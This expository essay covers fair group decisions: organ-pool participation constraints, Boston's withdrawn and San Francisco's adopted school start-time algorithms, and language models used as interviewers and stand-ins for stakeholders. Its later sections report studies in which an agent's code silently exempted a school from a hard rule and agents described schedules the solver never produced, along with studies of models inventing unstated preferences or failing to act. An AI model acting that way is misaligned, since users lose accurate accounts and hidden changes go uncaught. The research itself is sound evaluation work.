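Some stakeholders can leave a shared system. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that can keep their own waiting lists or share one. Sharing saves organs that would otherwise go to waste because no compatible patient is waiting nearby. It also moves organs from regions with many donors to regions with few, so a region can lose more than it gains.

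In Okada's main example, the first region has one organ for every two new patients and the second has one for every thirty. Some patients gain twice as much from a transplant as others. A policy that maximises total benefit ranks the second region's high-benefit patients above the first region's low-benefit patients, so the first region ends up worse off than it would be alone.

The remedy is a *participation constraint*, a hard requirement that no region do worse than it would with its own list. Okada proves that there is always a shared policy that makes every region better off, so the constraint can always be met. The table gives each patient's chance of a transplant, calculated from Okada's results.

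| Patients | Separate lists | Shared list, no region loses | Shared list, no type of patient loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, high benefit | 40.0% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| Region 1, low benefit | 26.5% | 16.7% | 26.5% |
| Region 2, high benefit | 3.9% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| Region 2, low benefit | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

With the regional constraint, total benefit is about 52% higher than with separate lists. In this example, the constraint has the same effect as doubling the value of every transplant in the first region. The first region's low-benefit patients then rank equally with the second region's high-benefit patients, and a lottery at registration decides which of them go first. About 46% of those low-benefit patients move up.

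Those patients still do worse than they would with separate lists, because the constraint protects only their region's average. Protecting each type of patient separately reduces the total benefit by 4.4%.

Okada also applied the model to 2023 figures for kidneys in the 11 US transplant regions. One national list that treated all patients alike produced 2.58% more transplants than separate lists, but it left four regions worse off. In the worst case, the share of a region's patients who received a kidney fell by 34 percentage points. Adding participation constraints preserved the full increase in transplants and left no region worse off.

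This result is less impressive than it looks because the kidney version has only one type of patient. Every policy that wastes no usable organs therefore produces the same number of transplants, so protecting the regions cannot reduce that number. The kidney version also assumes a 20% chance that a kidney suits a patient, and Okada does not present the exercise as an assessment of the current US system.

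A participation constraint also preserves any advantage a region started with. High-benefit patients in the first region have a 45% chance of a transplant, and equally deserving patients in the second have an 11% chance, because of where they live. Opponents of the new lung weights cite a federal rule that residence should affect access as little as possible, and that rule would also count against this constraint. The constraint is easier to defend as a way to get regions to cooperate than as a principle of fairness.

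### A group that still loses

In the school district, too, group averages can hide people who lose out. Most of the children who start early under B live on the farm routes. Suppose the parents on those routes have the same weights as other parents of young children but consider only their own children, who start early under A and B but not under C. They would score A at 0.30, B at 0.22 and C at 0.70.

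If the district counts the farm parents as a fourth group, the worst-off rule selects A instead of B. Their children still catch the early bus, and they gain only the lower cost and the later start for teenagers. Giving them more weight in the average does not help them much either. If the other three groups share the remaining weight equally, the choice changes from B to A once the farm parents have about 28% of the weight, and to C only when they have more than half.

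No fair rule is likely to give a small group that much. The district could promise that farm families will never do worse than they do now, but their current timetable may already be bad. Little would force the district to keep its promise, since most farm families cannot take their children out of school, whereas a region can threaten to keep its organs. The district might help these families more by adding options, such as a second bus or a heated shelter at the stop, than by changing how it counts their votes.

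Another option is to take turns. Bachmann and colleagues suggest checking whether the same groups keep losing over a long series of decisions. They also describe a proportional standard, under which a group with 10% of the weight should influence at least 10% of the decisions. For a yearly timetable, that could mean the farms get their way one year in ten. A child spends about six years at school before turning 11, so some farm families would never get a turn.

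## Seeing, changing and rejecting the recommendation

Farm families can bargain over whose turn it is to have the early bus only if they know beforehand that it would stop at their own gate. In December 2017, Boston families learned their school's new hours from a finished list, which the district withdrew after two weeks of protest. San Francisco changed every school's hours in 2021 with help from two of the researchers who had worked on Boston's plan, and it kept the new hours.

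### What Boston asked its families

Boston's 125 public schools opened at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 a.m., so that one bus could serve several schools. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73% of secondary pupils started at 8:00 a.m. or earlier, which the American Academy of Pediatrics considers too early for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished at about 4:10 p.m., and parents complained that young children were walking home in the dark.

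Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the district's competition for better bus routes, then wrote a program to choose the schools' starting times as well. Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* lists the goals the program had to balance: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for young children, the needs of pupils in special education, a fairer spread of good starting times between groups, and a lower bus bill.

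Boston Public Schools consulted widely before it settled on a plan. In *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a set of slides for the governing School Committee, officials counted about 20,000 people as "engaged", although roughly half of these were website views. The rest included 6,365 parents and 2,102 school staff who answered a survey, and more than 300 people who came to 17 events.

The survey asked people to rate each starting time from 7:00 to 9:30, for themselves or their child, on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular. But at one large elementary school, where 76 parents answered, every starting time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Officials quoted a parent who concluded from this that the district should take parental preference "largely off the table" and plan around efficiency and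 children's biology.

These ratings showed which start times families liked, but not what they would give up to get them. A swing question would have asked a mother whether she would accept a 7:15 start for her six-year-old so that teenagers across the city could start after 8:00. Parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance complained in the Bay State Banner that the district had asked about later start times for high schools but never about earlier ones for elementary schools. Citizens for Public Schools (2018), an advocacy group, told the School Committee that in 18 months of consultation the district had never shown parents the changes it was considering.

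### The list of new hours

The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December, and the district published each school's hours the next day. The plan was a large improvement by the measures its designers had chosen. The share of secondary pupils starting after 8:00 would rise from 27% to more than 94%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. About 54% of pupils in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, the hour that parents wanted most. Ellen Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that white pupils had previously been the only group for whom this was the most common slot, and that only 39% of them started then. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* estimates the saving at $12m a year, though press accounts give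 higher figures.

To achieve this, the plan changed the hours of 105 of the 125 schools (84%), according to the local radio station WBUR (2017). The median change was one hour. In WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*, reporter Max Larkin found that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later.

The Mendell, an elementary school, would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10. A father there whose wife also worked expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. The Henderson, which teaches disabled and non-disabled pupils together from kindergarten through high school, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One of its pupils, a three-year-old with a feeding tube, already needed almost two hours to get out of the house. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils and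 wanted high schools to start later, so the Henderson's earlier start conflicted with both aims. Someone checking the list against those aims could have caught the conflict.

A petition against the plan gathered nearly 9,000 signatures. More than 80 people signed up to complain at the next School Committee meeting, according to WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017), although parents had mostly accepted the change for high schools. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new hours. He wrote in a letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the new hours had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

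The district kept the new bus routes it had introduced that summer. The routes cut the fleet by about 50 buses, or 7%, and saved an estimated $3m to $5m a year without changing any school's hours.

Chang's explanation points to an attribute missing from the plan's headline results: how far each school's hours would move. Families arrange jobs, childcare and siblings' schedules around the existing hours, so a 7:15 start does more harm to a family used to 9:30 than to one used to 7:30. Michelle Wu, the president of the City Council, proposed a hard limit of one hour on how far any school's hours could move from one year to the next. The list exceeded that limit for at least 22 schools.

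Such a limit rules out so many timetables that it leaves less room to meet other goals. In a district with ten schools and three possible starting times, only 201 of the 59,049 timetables change the hours of two schools or fewer. Goodman thinks families might have chosen more stability if they had been able to try out the model before its release, and that they would have got less equity as a result.

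### Whose objections prevailed

Joi Ito, then at MIT's Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan. The following month the designers showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all of them were white, in a district where white families make up about 15% of the school population. Ito came to think the new schedule was better overall than the old one, and that the families who stood to gain from it had probably been less attentive. On this account, a privileged minority was defending good school hours that the plan would have shared with other families.

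But civil rights groups opposed the plan too. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organisations argued that it would move more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80% of Asian ones, to start times before 8:00 or after 9:00. Their figures are compatible with the district's 54%, which covers pupils of all ages. The plan presumably gave many of the popular start times between 8:00 and 9:00 to secondary schools, so it could treat each race equally overall and still give young children of every race a poor result.

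The groups also disputed the measure in the district's analysis, which compared starting times across racial groups. It did not account for an early finish being harder for parents in low-wage jobs, who are less able to leave work at 1:55 or pay somebody else to collect a child.

High-school pupils, the main intended beneficiaries, may not have agreed either. Citizens for Public Schools reports that a youth programme asked about three dozen of them and found them unanimously opposed, partly because a later finish would interfere with jobs and with collecting younger siblings. The sample was small and came from one programme. The group's claim that nobody had asked the students also seems to conflict with the district's slides, which list meetings with more than 100 students.

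A photograph of one crowd shows a weakness of protest as a way to learn what people value. A family losing two hours of sleep has a strong reason to attend a meeting, while a family whose teenager gains half an hour has hardly any, and parents who work in the evening may miss it whether they gain or lose. The photograph is weak evidence about everyone who opposed the plan, and the race of the protesters does not show whether their objections were sound.

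### A spreadsheet in San Francisco

California passed a law in 2019 barring middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30. San Francisco, whose schools had as many as 18 different starting times, had to comply by autumn 2022. In December 2020, with lessons online because of the pandemic, the district's chief of operations asked Delarue for help.

Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, that the researchers stopped looking for "the best" schedule and instead looked for ones that were "good enough" and would not wreck the bus budget. They replaced Boston's detailed calculation of transport costs with a simpler approximation, which cut the time to produce a schedule from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules and built a spreadsheet where officials could tick the conditions they wanted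 and see the best schedules that met them.

Speed matters here because it lets officials answer their own questions. An official who wonders what it would cost for neighbouring schools to finish at the same time can find out during a meeting, instead of sending a request to the researchers and waiting. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Zhen Lian and Martin analyse this kind of delay with a mathematical model. They find that when two teams with different expertise need each other's results, they spend much of their time waiting, and making them less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster.

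The district chose a schedule in which every school starts at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and announced it in SFUSD's *Full Fall 2021 Return with New Bell Schedules* (2021). All 133 schools got new schedules, and the district saved more than $5m a year on transport. Many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time so that their teachers can train together. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the same three start times.

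This way of working is called *interactive optimisation*. People look at a solution, object to it or change the requirements, and the system solves the problem again. Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) made an early case for it, arguing that people must understand a solver's answer before they can justify it or carry it out. Drossman and colleagues have since tested chatbots in place of the spreadsheet.

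Interaction also helps when nobody can say in advance how strict a limit should be. San Francisco planned new zones within which families would choose an elementary school. *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, reports that no map could meet all of the district's ideal limits, which included exact racial balance between zones. Staff could not say how much imbalance they would tolerate without knowing how it would affect other measures, so the researchers drew maps, staff revised the limits, and the researchers redrew the maps. In simulations, only maps with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved pupils in them. A map with 18 zones put many more children in a school within half a mile of home. Staff still had to choose between diversity and distance, but they could see how much of one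 they would lose by favoring the other.

### What San Francisco's families thought

In spring 2022, the district surveyed families and staff about the new hours. Delarue and his colleagues describe a survey of about 27,000 people, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved of the changes.

Shrey Patel's research poster *Surprise?* (2023) gives more detailed results, based on 6,304 responses. The figure of 27,000 is therefore probably the number of people invited, of whom just under a quarter replied. Response rates ranged from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's pupils by race, school and other characteristics, which moved the average by no more than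 0.04. Reweighting cannot correct for differences in opinion between people who answer surveys and similar people who don't.

| Group | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Parents who got their first choice of time | 4.09 |
| Parents who got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Parents who got their third choice | 1.84 |
| Asian families | 3.41 |
| White families | 3.24 |
| African American families | 2.98 |

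The averages for first and third choices differ by more than two points on a four-point range. If the three averages cover everyone who answered, between 39% and 63% got their first choice, and those people account for the favourable overall result. A careful process may have improved the district's decision, but the people who lost were not content with it.

Satisfaction also fell by 0.031 points for each minute that a school's start time moved later. If this rate held over the 50 minutes between neighbouring slots, satisfaction would fall by about 1.5 points. Boston's angriest parents objected to earlier starts, which suggests neither city could have relied on a simple rule such as "later is better".

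The survey covered only elementary and kindergarten-to-eighth-grade schools (SFUSD, 2022). It therefore omitted families with children only in high school, even though the law was meant to improve high school hours.

### What two cities can show about cause

San Francisco explored thousands of answers while Boston presented one, but that may not fully explain why San Francisco succeeded and Boston failed. The designers think the interactive tools helped, and they are well placed to judge. San Francisco also had a legal deadline, and its pupils were returning from a year at home, so their families had to set new morning routines anyway. Its earliest start was 7:50, compared with 7:15 in Boston. Any of these differences could have softened the opposition.

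The two cities also measured acceptance differently. Boston's opponents protested through a petition and at a crowded meeting before the plan took effect, while San Francisco surveyed people after they had had a year to adapt to the change. A survey in Boston might also have found a majority in favour, given how many pupils stood to gain.

The San Francisco case also does not test the most common criticism of Boston, that parents had not seen what the plan meant for their own child. District officials used the spreadsheet, and the published accounts do not describe parents using it. A fair test would give parents in some randomly chosen neighbourhoods their own school's proposed hours and a tool to explore alternatives before the vote, and give parents elsewhere only the general goals. It would then compare the two groups' views before and after the change.

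Even so, the Boston case is a good reason to show people the concrete result early. A one-page draft for each school would have revealed the Henderson's 7:15 start before the vote, whether or not it made other parents more willing to accept their own schools' start times.

### Searching for alternatives that are almost as good

A spreadsheet of alternatives is useful only if the alternatives differ substantially. The three cheapest timetables in a large district might be identical except for one school. Analysts therefore use a method called *modelling to generate alternatives*, in which they use the solver to find options that cost a little more than the cheapest but differ from it as much as possible.

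The solver first finds the lowest possible cost, f*. It then solves a new problem:

minimise Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f*.

Here f(x) is the cost of an option, the xᵢ are its features, such as the number of early starts, and the wᵢ are weights that the analyst changes from one run to the next. The slack, ε, is the extra cost the analyst will allow, as a share of the minimum cost. The solver now treats cost as a constraint and optimizes the weighted features instead.

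In the fictional school district, the cheapest timetable costs $40m. A slack of 10% allows timetables costing up to $44m, and a solver that minimises early starts within that limit returns B. With a slack of 25%, it returns C. In Boston, the same method could have looked for the schedule that moved the fewest schools while still saving, say, 80% of the money.

The method can also reveal attributes that the formula omits. If planners publish ten very different timetables, one may avoid the unlit bus stop, and a mother who prefers that timetable can explain why. But this depends on luck unless the analyst varies the features that people care about.

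Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, used interviews to rely less on luck. Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which has 37,600 students, needs an energy supply without greenhouse gas emissions by 2045. The researchers interviewed 16 people about their objectives, including managers, building staff, student representatives and a climate campaigner. From the interviews, they defined 11 attributes, among them investment cost, the space that equipment takes up on campus, and the number of lorries delivering fuel.

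They then worked out which technologies raise or lower each attribute. For example, only pellet boilers and plants that burn biowaste need fuel lorries, so the solver looked for plans that used these technologies as much as possible, and then as little as possible. It repeated the search for other attributes at five levels of slack, from 1% to 30%. Including the cheapest plan, this produced 691 plans, some of them identical. For four attributes, including investment cost and campus space, the new method found a clearly wider range than a standard search that varied one technology at a time. For the others, the standard search had already covered almost the whole range.

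In a second round of interviews, the researchers elicited swing weights and value curves from 11 stakeholders, counting two people who answered jointly as one. No plan ranked first for all of them. The stakeholders with the most similar rankings belonged to different institutional groups, so a committee with one seat for each department could easily misrepresent its members.

Most of the 11 also rejected what a weighted sum implied about hypothetical plans, because they did not want good results on some objectives to offset a very bad result on another. The researchers instead used a weighted power mean with r = 0.2. With that value, the fictional district's office would choose timetable B over A. But a weighted sum fitted the heart-transplant volunteers' choices fairly well. The two studies asked different questions about different decisions, so an analyst would be wise to test the formula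 for each new decision.

The Bochum study shows how interviews can guide a search, but nobody had to accept any of the plans, most of which lie two decades in the future. It also leaves open how much extra cost to allow. Bergup and colleagues stopped at 30% because earlier research suggests that people generally accept extra costs up to that level. A school district that offered parents every timetable within 30% of the cheapest could end up spending as much as $12m more a year, and taxpayers might want a say in that limit before parents choose.

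### Overrides as evidence

People continue to react to a system once it is in use. An *override* is a human decision to depart from the system's recommendation. It can reveal a fault in the formula or in the person, as when coordinators offer organs out of sequence.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used overrides to improve a packing algorithm in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. The algorithm chose a box for each order to make good use of space, but it didn't account for the packers, who sometimes took a larger box. Some had information the algorithm lacked, while others found its tight packing plans too complicated to follow. The researchers trained a model to predict which orders packers would move to larger boxes and adjusted the instructions for those orders beforehand. In a randomised field experiment, packers then switched to larger boxes less often and packed the affected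 orders faster.

Judges' overrides look much less useful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Such decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody learns whether a jailed person would have committed an offence or missed a court date if released. The researchers developed a method that allows for these missing results and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

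The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues find suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. A court would lose their contribution if it banned overrides, but it would get many more bad decisions if it encouraged every judge to override freely.

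The two studies are compatible. A packer who picks a box that is too small finds out within a minute, while a judge may never learn how a decision turned out. The warehouse researchers also looked for patterns in when packers departed from the instructions, changed the instructions, and tested the result, rather than assuming that the packers were right.

The bail study evaluates the judges' decisions by whether defendants commit misconduct before trial. A judge might release someone at moderate risk because she thinks that holding an unconvicted person for months is wrong, and that override would count as an error if the person then missed a court date. More data could not show whether she was right, because the algorithm predicts misconduct and her decision would rest on a moral view about detention.

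An organisation that wants to learn from overrides therefore has to record the reason for each one as well as how often they happen. Suppose one of the school district's drivers departs from the timetable by skipping a lane because the bus can't turn round there. Somebody can check this by visiting the lane, and if it's true, the system needs a new hard limit. Another driver waits two minutes for a child who is often late, which suggests that the formula gives punctuality too much weight relative to avoiding leaving children behind. A third finishes his route early to avoid traffic on his way home. A count would treat all three departures alike, and a model trained on it might learn to imitate the third driver.

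### Does the power to change a recommendation make people accept it?

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to make forecasts for money and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and allowing larger adjustments made little further difference. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast better, because more of them used the algorithm.

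This result supports giving officials a spreadsheet with boxes to tick, but it does not transfer easily to parents. A participant who adjusted a forecast affected only her own payment, whereas a parent who moves her school's start time from 7:15 to 8:15 takes a bus from another school. And if very little control is enough to win people over, a district could get parents to accept a timetable that is no better than before by offering them a trivial choice, such as which side of the road the bus stop is on.

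Surveys that ask whether people want algorithms to decide at all are discouraging. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks, and strong majorities in every country preferred a human decision maker. People were more flexible in the experiments described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*. They chose whichever option was cheaper, faster and more accurate, though they chose humans more often as the stakes rose. They also tended to stay with the default, so a school district that already uses an algorithm may meet less resistance than a district that proposes to introduce one.

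Neither study asked about school hours, and "human or algorithm" is a poor description of the choice in Boston. Protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms", but officials had set the objectives and the School Committee had voted for the policy. Martin told Education Week's Sarah Sparks that the algorithm could only show trade-offs, not make a political decision (*Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*, 2019).

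Boston's families had no way to get a particular result changed. On its website, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters of explanation to employers and transfers to other schools, but it did not offer to rerun the program for a school with a good case. Goodman proposes that cities require a tool for this when they commission an algorithm, so that a family can see how changing one school's hours would affect the others. The Henderson's parents could then have asked what it would cost to keep their school's 8:30 start, and the district would have had to give them a figure or restore the old time.

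## Language models as interviewers and as stand-ins for stakeholders

To use the district's solver to answer a Henderson parent's question about an 8:30 start, someone would have had to turn the question into a constraint, run the program and explain the result. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work, and designers use them in three ways.

A language model acting as an interviewer asks a person what she wants and uses her answer to pick the next question. A model acting as a translator turns her words into something a solver can use. If a parent says she doesn't want her son out in the dark, the model might forbid the earliest slot for his school, run the solver again and describe the new timetable to her. A model acting as a stand-in answers as the parent supposedly would, based on a designer's description of her and her priorities. A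 real person can correct an interviewer or a translator, but there may be no real person in a stand-in's conversation to notice a mistake.

### Learning which question to ask next

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to ask people about their taste in films. They started from complete profiles, with entries such as favourite genres and directors. A larger model ordered the entries from general to specific and wrote questions that the entries would answer. The researchers then removed the entries step by step, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. Each step produced a training example that paired the incomplete profile with the question that would recover the entry just removed. From these examples, the small model learned to ask about genres and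 decades first, then work towards directors and special effects.

The researchers tested the trained model by having it ask a second model up to ten questions, which the second model answered from a hidden profile. The first model's reconstruction of that profile scored 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 before training.

No real person answered these questions. A language model wrote the profiles from people's film ratings, and every training question already had a recorded answer. The method therefore teaches a model to recover the kinds of preference that designers already record, whereas a school district needs an interviewer that can discover concerns nobody has recorded, such as the unlit bus stop. Asking general questions before specific ones makes the conversation natural, but this order ignores whether an answer could change the recommendation,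 which is the criterion for choosing questions under minimax regret.

### Choosing among thousands of options

Sometimes the difficulty is choosing among the solutions a solver has already produced. Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, started with 4,938 university exam timetables, all on the Pareto frontier, and a written description of the decision-maker's preferences. They tried two methods, each limited to 25 requests to a language model.

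In the first method, the model turns the description into weights, and a program finds the timetable with the highest weighted sum. The model then revises the weights based on that timetable's figures. The second method uses a tournament instead of a formula. The model takes a random batch of 32 timetables and picks the one that best fits the description. It repeats this for 23 more batches, then chooses among the winners.

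Jovine and colleagues also tested both methods on flights and headphones. For each task, one experienced person had ranked the best 11 to 16 options. The two methods tended to do better than equal weights or a single request to rank everything, but the weights method did poorly when the description contained firm limits. It did much better after the researchers dropped a strict budget and some required features from the headphones request, while the tournament did well with either version.

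The tournament depends more on luck. With 24 batches of 32, any particular exam timetable has only about a one in seven chance of appearing, so even a perfect judge would usually not see the best one. This matters less if many other timetables are nearly as good.

Jovine and colleagues also gave the written wishes to a few other people and asked them to choose. Many of these people's first choices were not on the expert's list. The lists were short, so the choices may still have been reasonable, but different readers clearly chose different options from the same words.

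### A conversation with a solver

Drossman and colleagues tested all three uses together. Their "optimisation agent", a language model connected to a solver, interviewed simulated stakeholders and translated their wishes. The task was to assign one of three starting times to each of ten San Francisco schools, which had 5,857 pupils in total.

Each simulated stakeholder had a hidden utility function with three parts: when its own school starts, whether the largest number of pupils starting at once stays below a threshold, and whether the average change from current hours stays below a second threshold. The researchers wrote 109 of these functions and combined each with two ways of speaking, vague or precise, and two kinds of feedback, which made 436 simulated parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators.

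The agent first proposes a schedule. A program scores it with the hidden function and reports to the simulated stakeholder either only whether it is the best attainable schedule, or also which parts fall short. The stakeholder replies in everyday language, for example "Drop-off before 8 is tough for our family." The agent then changes the model and runs the solver again. The conversation ends when the agent proposes the best schedule, the stakeholder decides to stop, or 20 turns have passed.

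The full study included 3,488 conversations. The table shows results for the best of four agent designs, scored as a share of the highest attainable utility.

| Form of interaction | Best schedule reached | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting schedule) | 8.3% | 0.56 |
| One message and one reply | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| One message that tries to include everything, and one reply | 26.3% | 0.75 |
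| Conversation | **65.1%** | **0.93** |

Drossman and colleagues attribute the gap to stakeholders discovering what they want as they see concrete schedules. A simpler explanation for some of the gap may be repeated attempts, since conversations averaged 6.5 turns and the program announced when the best schedule had appeared. Six independent guesses with a 16.7% chance each would succeed about two-thirds of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that misreads a wish once may well misread it again, but the comparison does not separate the effect of learning from the effect of repeated attempts.

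Real parents also have no program for checking whether a schedule is the best possible. The simulated stakeholders most like them, who spoke vaguely and learned only whether a schedule was the best, reached the best schedule 44% of the time.

### Four designs and an error nobody could see

The other three designs gave the agent less help. All four used the same language model, GPT-4.1.

| Design of the agent | Best schedule reached | Average score | Average turns |
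|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its own code, with no background | 31.4% | 0.81 | 8.8 |
| Writes code, with a description of the problem and a basic model | 50.2% | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| As above, and sees the solver's results as a readable timetable | 54.8% | 0.88 | 6.1 |
| As above, but uses four fixed tools instead of writing code | **65.1%** | **0.93** | 6.5 |

Without any background, the agent often tried schedules one by one instead of using a solver. Trying each one can work when there are 59,049 schedules, but not for a whole district. Agents that received the solver's raw output sometimes misread it and described a schedule the solver had not produced, which the stakeholder then commented on.

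The most worrying error came from an agent that wrote its own code. A simulated principal of Everett Middle School wanted pupils spread more evenly over the day. The agent offered to test what would happen if some schools had no starting time, and the principal agreed. The new code exempted McCoppin, a preschool, from the rule that every school must have exactly one starting time. The principal had no way of seeing this exemption. The code also numbered the schools inconsistently, so a reference to Everett pointed to the wrong school.

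The four tools can fix or forbid a school's starting time, change a weight, cap an objective, or undo an earlier change. None of them can leave a school without a starting time. When the same simulated principal asked for a 9:30 start and less disruption, the agent with tools reported that no schedule with a 9:30 start kept the average change below 16 minutes. It offered to raise that limit or try an 8:40 start instead.

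However, the tools fit this test unusually well because the hidden functions contained only starting times, crowding and average change, which are exactly what the tools adjust. No tool could handle a mother's objection to an unlit bus stop. Code could add a term for street lights, but it might also break a rule. A safer design would keep the tools and pass any request they cannot express to staff.

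The advantage of tools may also shrink as models improve. With GPT-5, the gap between the strongest and weakest designs fell from 34 to 19 percentage points, and today's models are considerably stronger than GPT-5. But a district can still check four tools once instead of checking new code after every conversation.

### When stated wishes do not settle the answer

Suppose a father ranks four improvements in this order: a street light, a later start, a shorter ride and a heated shelter. The district can afford either the light and the shelter or the later start and the shorter ride. His ranking doesn't show which pair he would prefer, so a good interviewer would ask him.

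Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four models to choose between bundles of items when the ranking of individual items did not settle which bundle was better. The models recognised that the answer was unsettled in 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the type of ranking. Otherwise they nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, usually without saying that this was an assumption. All four did so even when comparing one highly ranked item with as many as 20 others. When allowed to write code, the models wrote programs that contained the same kind of unstated assumption.

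The father might agree with the rule if the street light matters far more to him than anything else. But the rule is a form of strict priority, and he never stated one.

Adding "there is not enough information to decide" to a list of possible answers helps, but it can also lead models to choose that answer when they do have enough information. In another test, models had to infer a preference from stated ones. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the hardest questions of this type correctly without such a list of answers, but only a third of them with it.

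Newer models make this opposite error more often. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting. A model should act if an option is acceptable whatever the missing information turns out to be. If each possible answer leaves an acceptable option, but no single option is acceptable under all of them, it should ask. If no option meets the limits, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them. By this standard, an agent should stop questioning the mother once she has said she prefers timetable B to both A and C.

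Half of the tasks called for action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to act on 14% of these and made the wrong choice on fewer than 1% of the others, so 303 of its 321 errors were failures to act. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 failed to act on 22% of the tasks that called for action and made the wrong choice on 4% of the others.

The two studies are compatible. They tested different models on different problems, and Li and colleagues told the models that asking and changing the limits were possible responses, whereas Hosseini and colleagues did not mention these options in their basic questions. Li and colleagues also found that more detailed instructions helped. On 2,160 tasks, they spelled out what each response had to contain and asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The share of correct decisions rose from 92.6% to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and from 85.7% to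 94.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

A district could adopt the same precaution by requiring its agent to list which timetable would be best under each interpretation of a parent's wishes before asking her anything. An unnecessary question does less harm than an invented preference, but it still burdens the person answering. Of the 48 people who began the heart-transplant survey, 22 gave up before the end.

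### Models that play the stakeholders

The researchers wrote the utility functions for the simulated parents in San Francisco. Some designers go further and ask a language model what a patient or a doctor would value, then use its answers as weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice in two health-care settings.

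In the first, three agents played the intake staff, the doctor and the scheduler of an outpatient clinic. On a scale from 1 to 9, each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. The agents then saw one another's ratings and revised their own over three rounds. In one version they exchanged only numbers, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. For comparison, a formula moved every rating 35% of the way to the group average in each round.

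The researchers checked whether each agent still gave its own concern more weight than the other two agents gave it. For example, the doctor agent should give overtime more weight than the other two do. With three agents and four conditions, this made 12 tests.

| Stage | Own concern weighted more | Unclear | Own concern weighted less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
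| After exchanging arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After simple averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging always keeps the ratings in the same order because it shrinks every gap by the same proportion, so its perfect result is not evidence of good judgement. It does show that ratings can move closer together without erasing the differences between roles. Discussion did not reliably produce agreement. When the clinic faced heavy overtime, the agents' weights were about twice as far apart after discussion as before.

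Discussion also made the agents less responsive to waiting times at the clinic. Before discussion, longer waits raised the importance of waiting time by an average of 0.59 points. Afterwards, the increase was 0.29 points with numbers alone and 0.19 with arguments. The agents seem to have paid more attention to one another than to the waiting times. In the later rounds, 96% of the valid responses cited another agent's argument, but when waits were long, only 9% of responses mentioned the waiting time.

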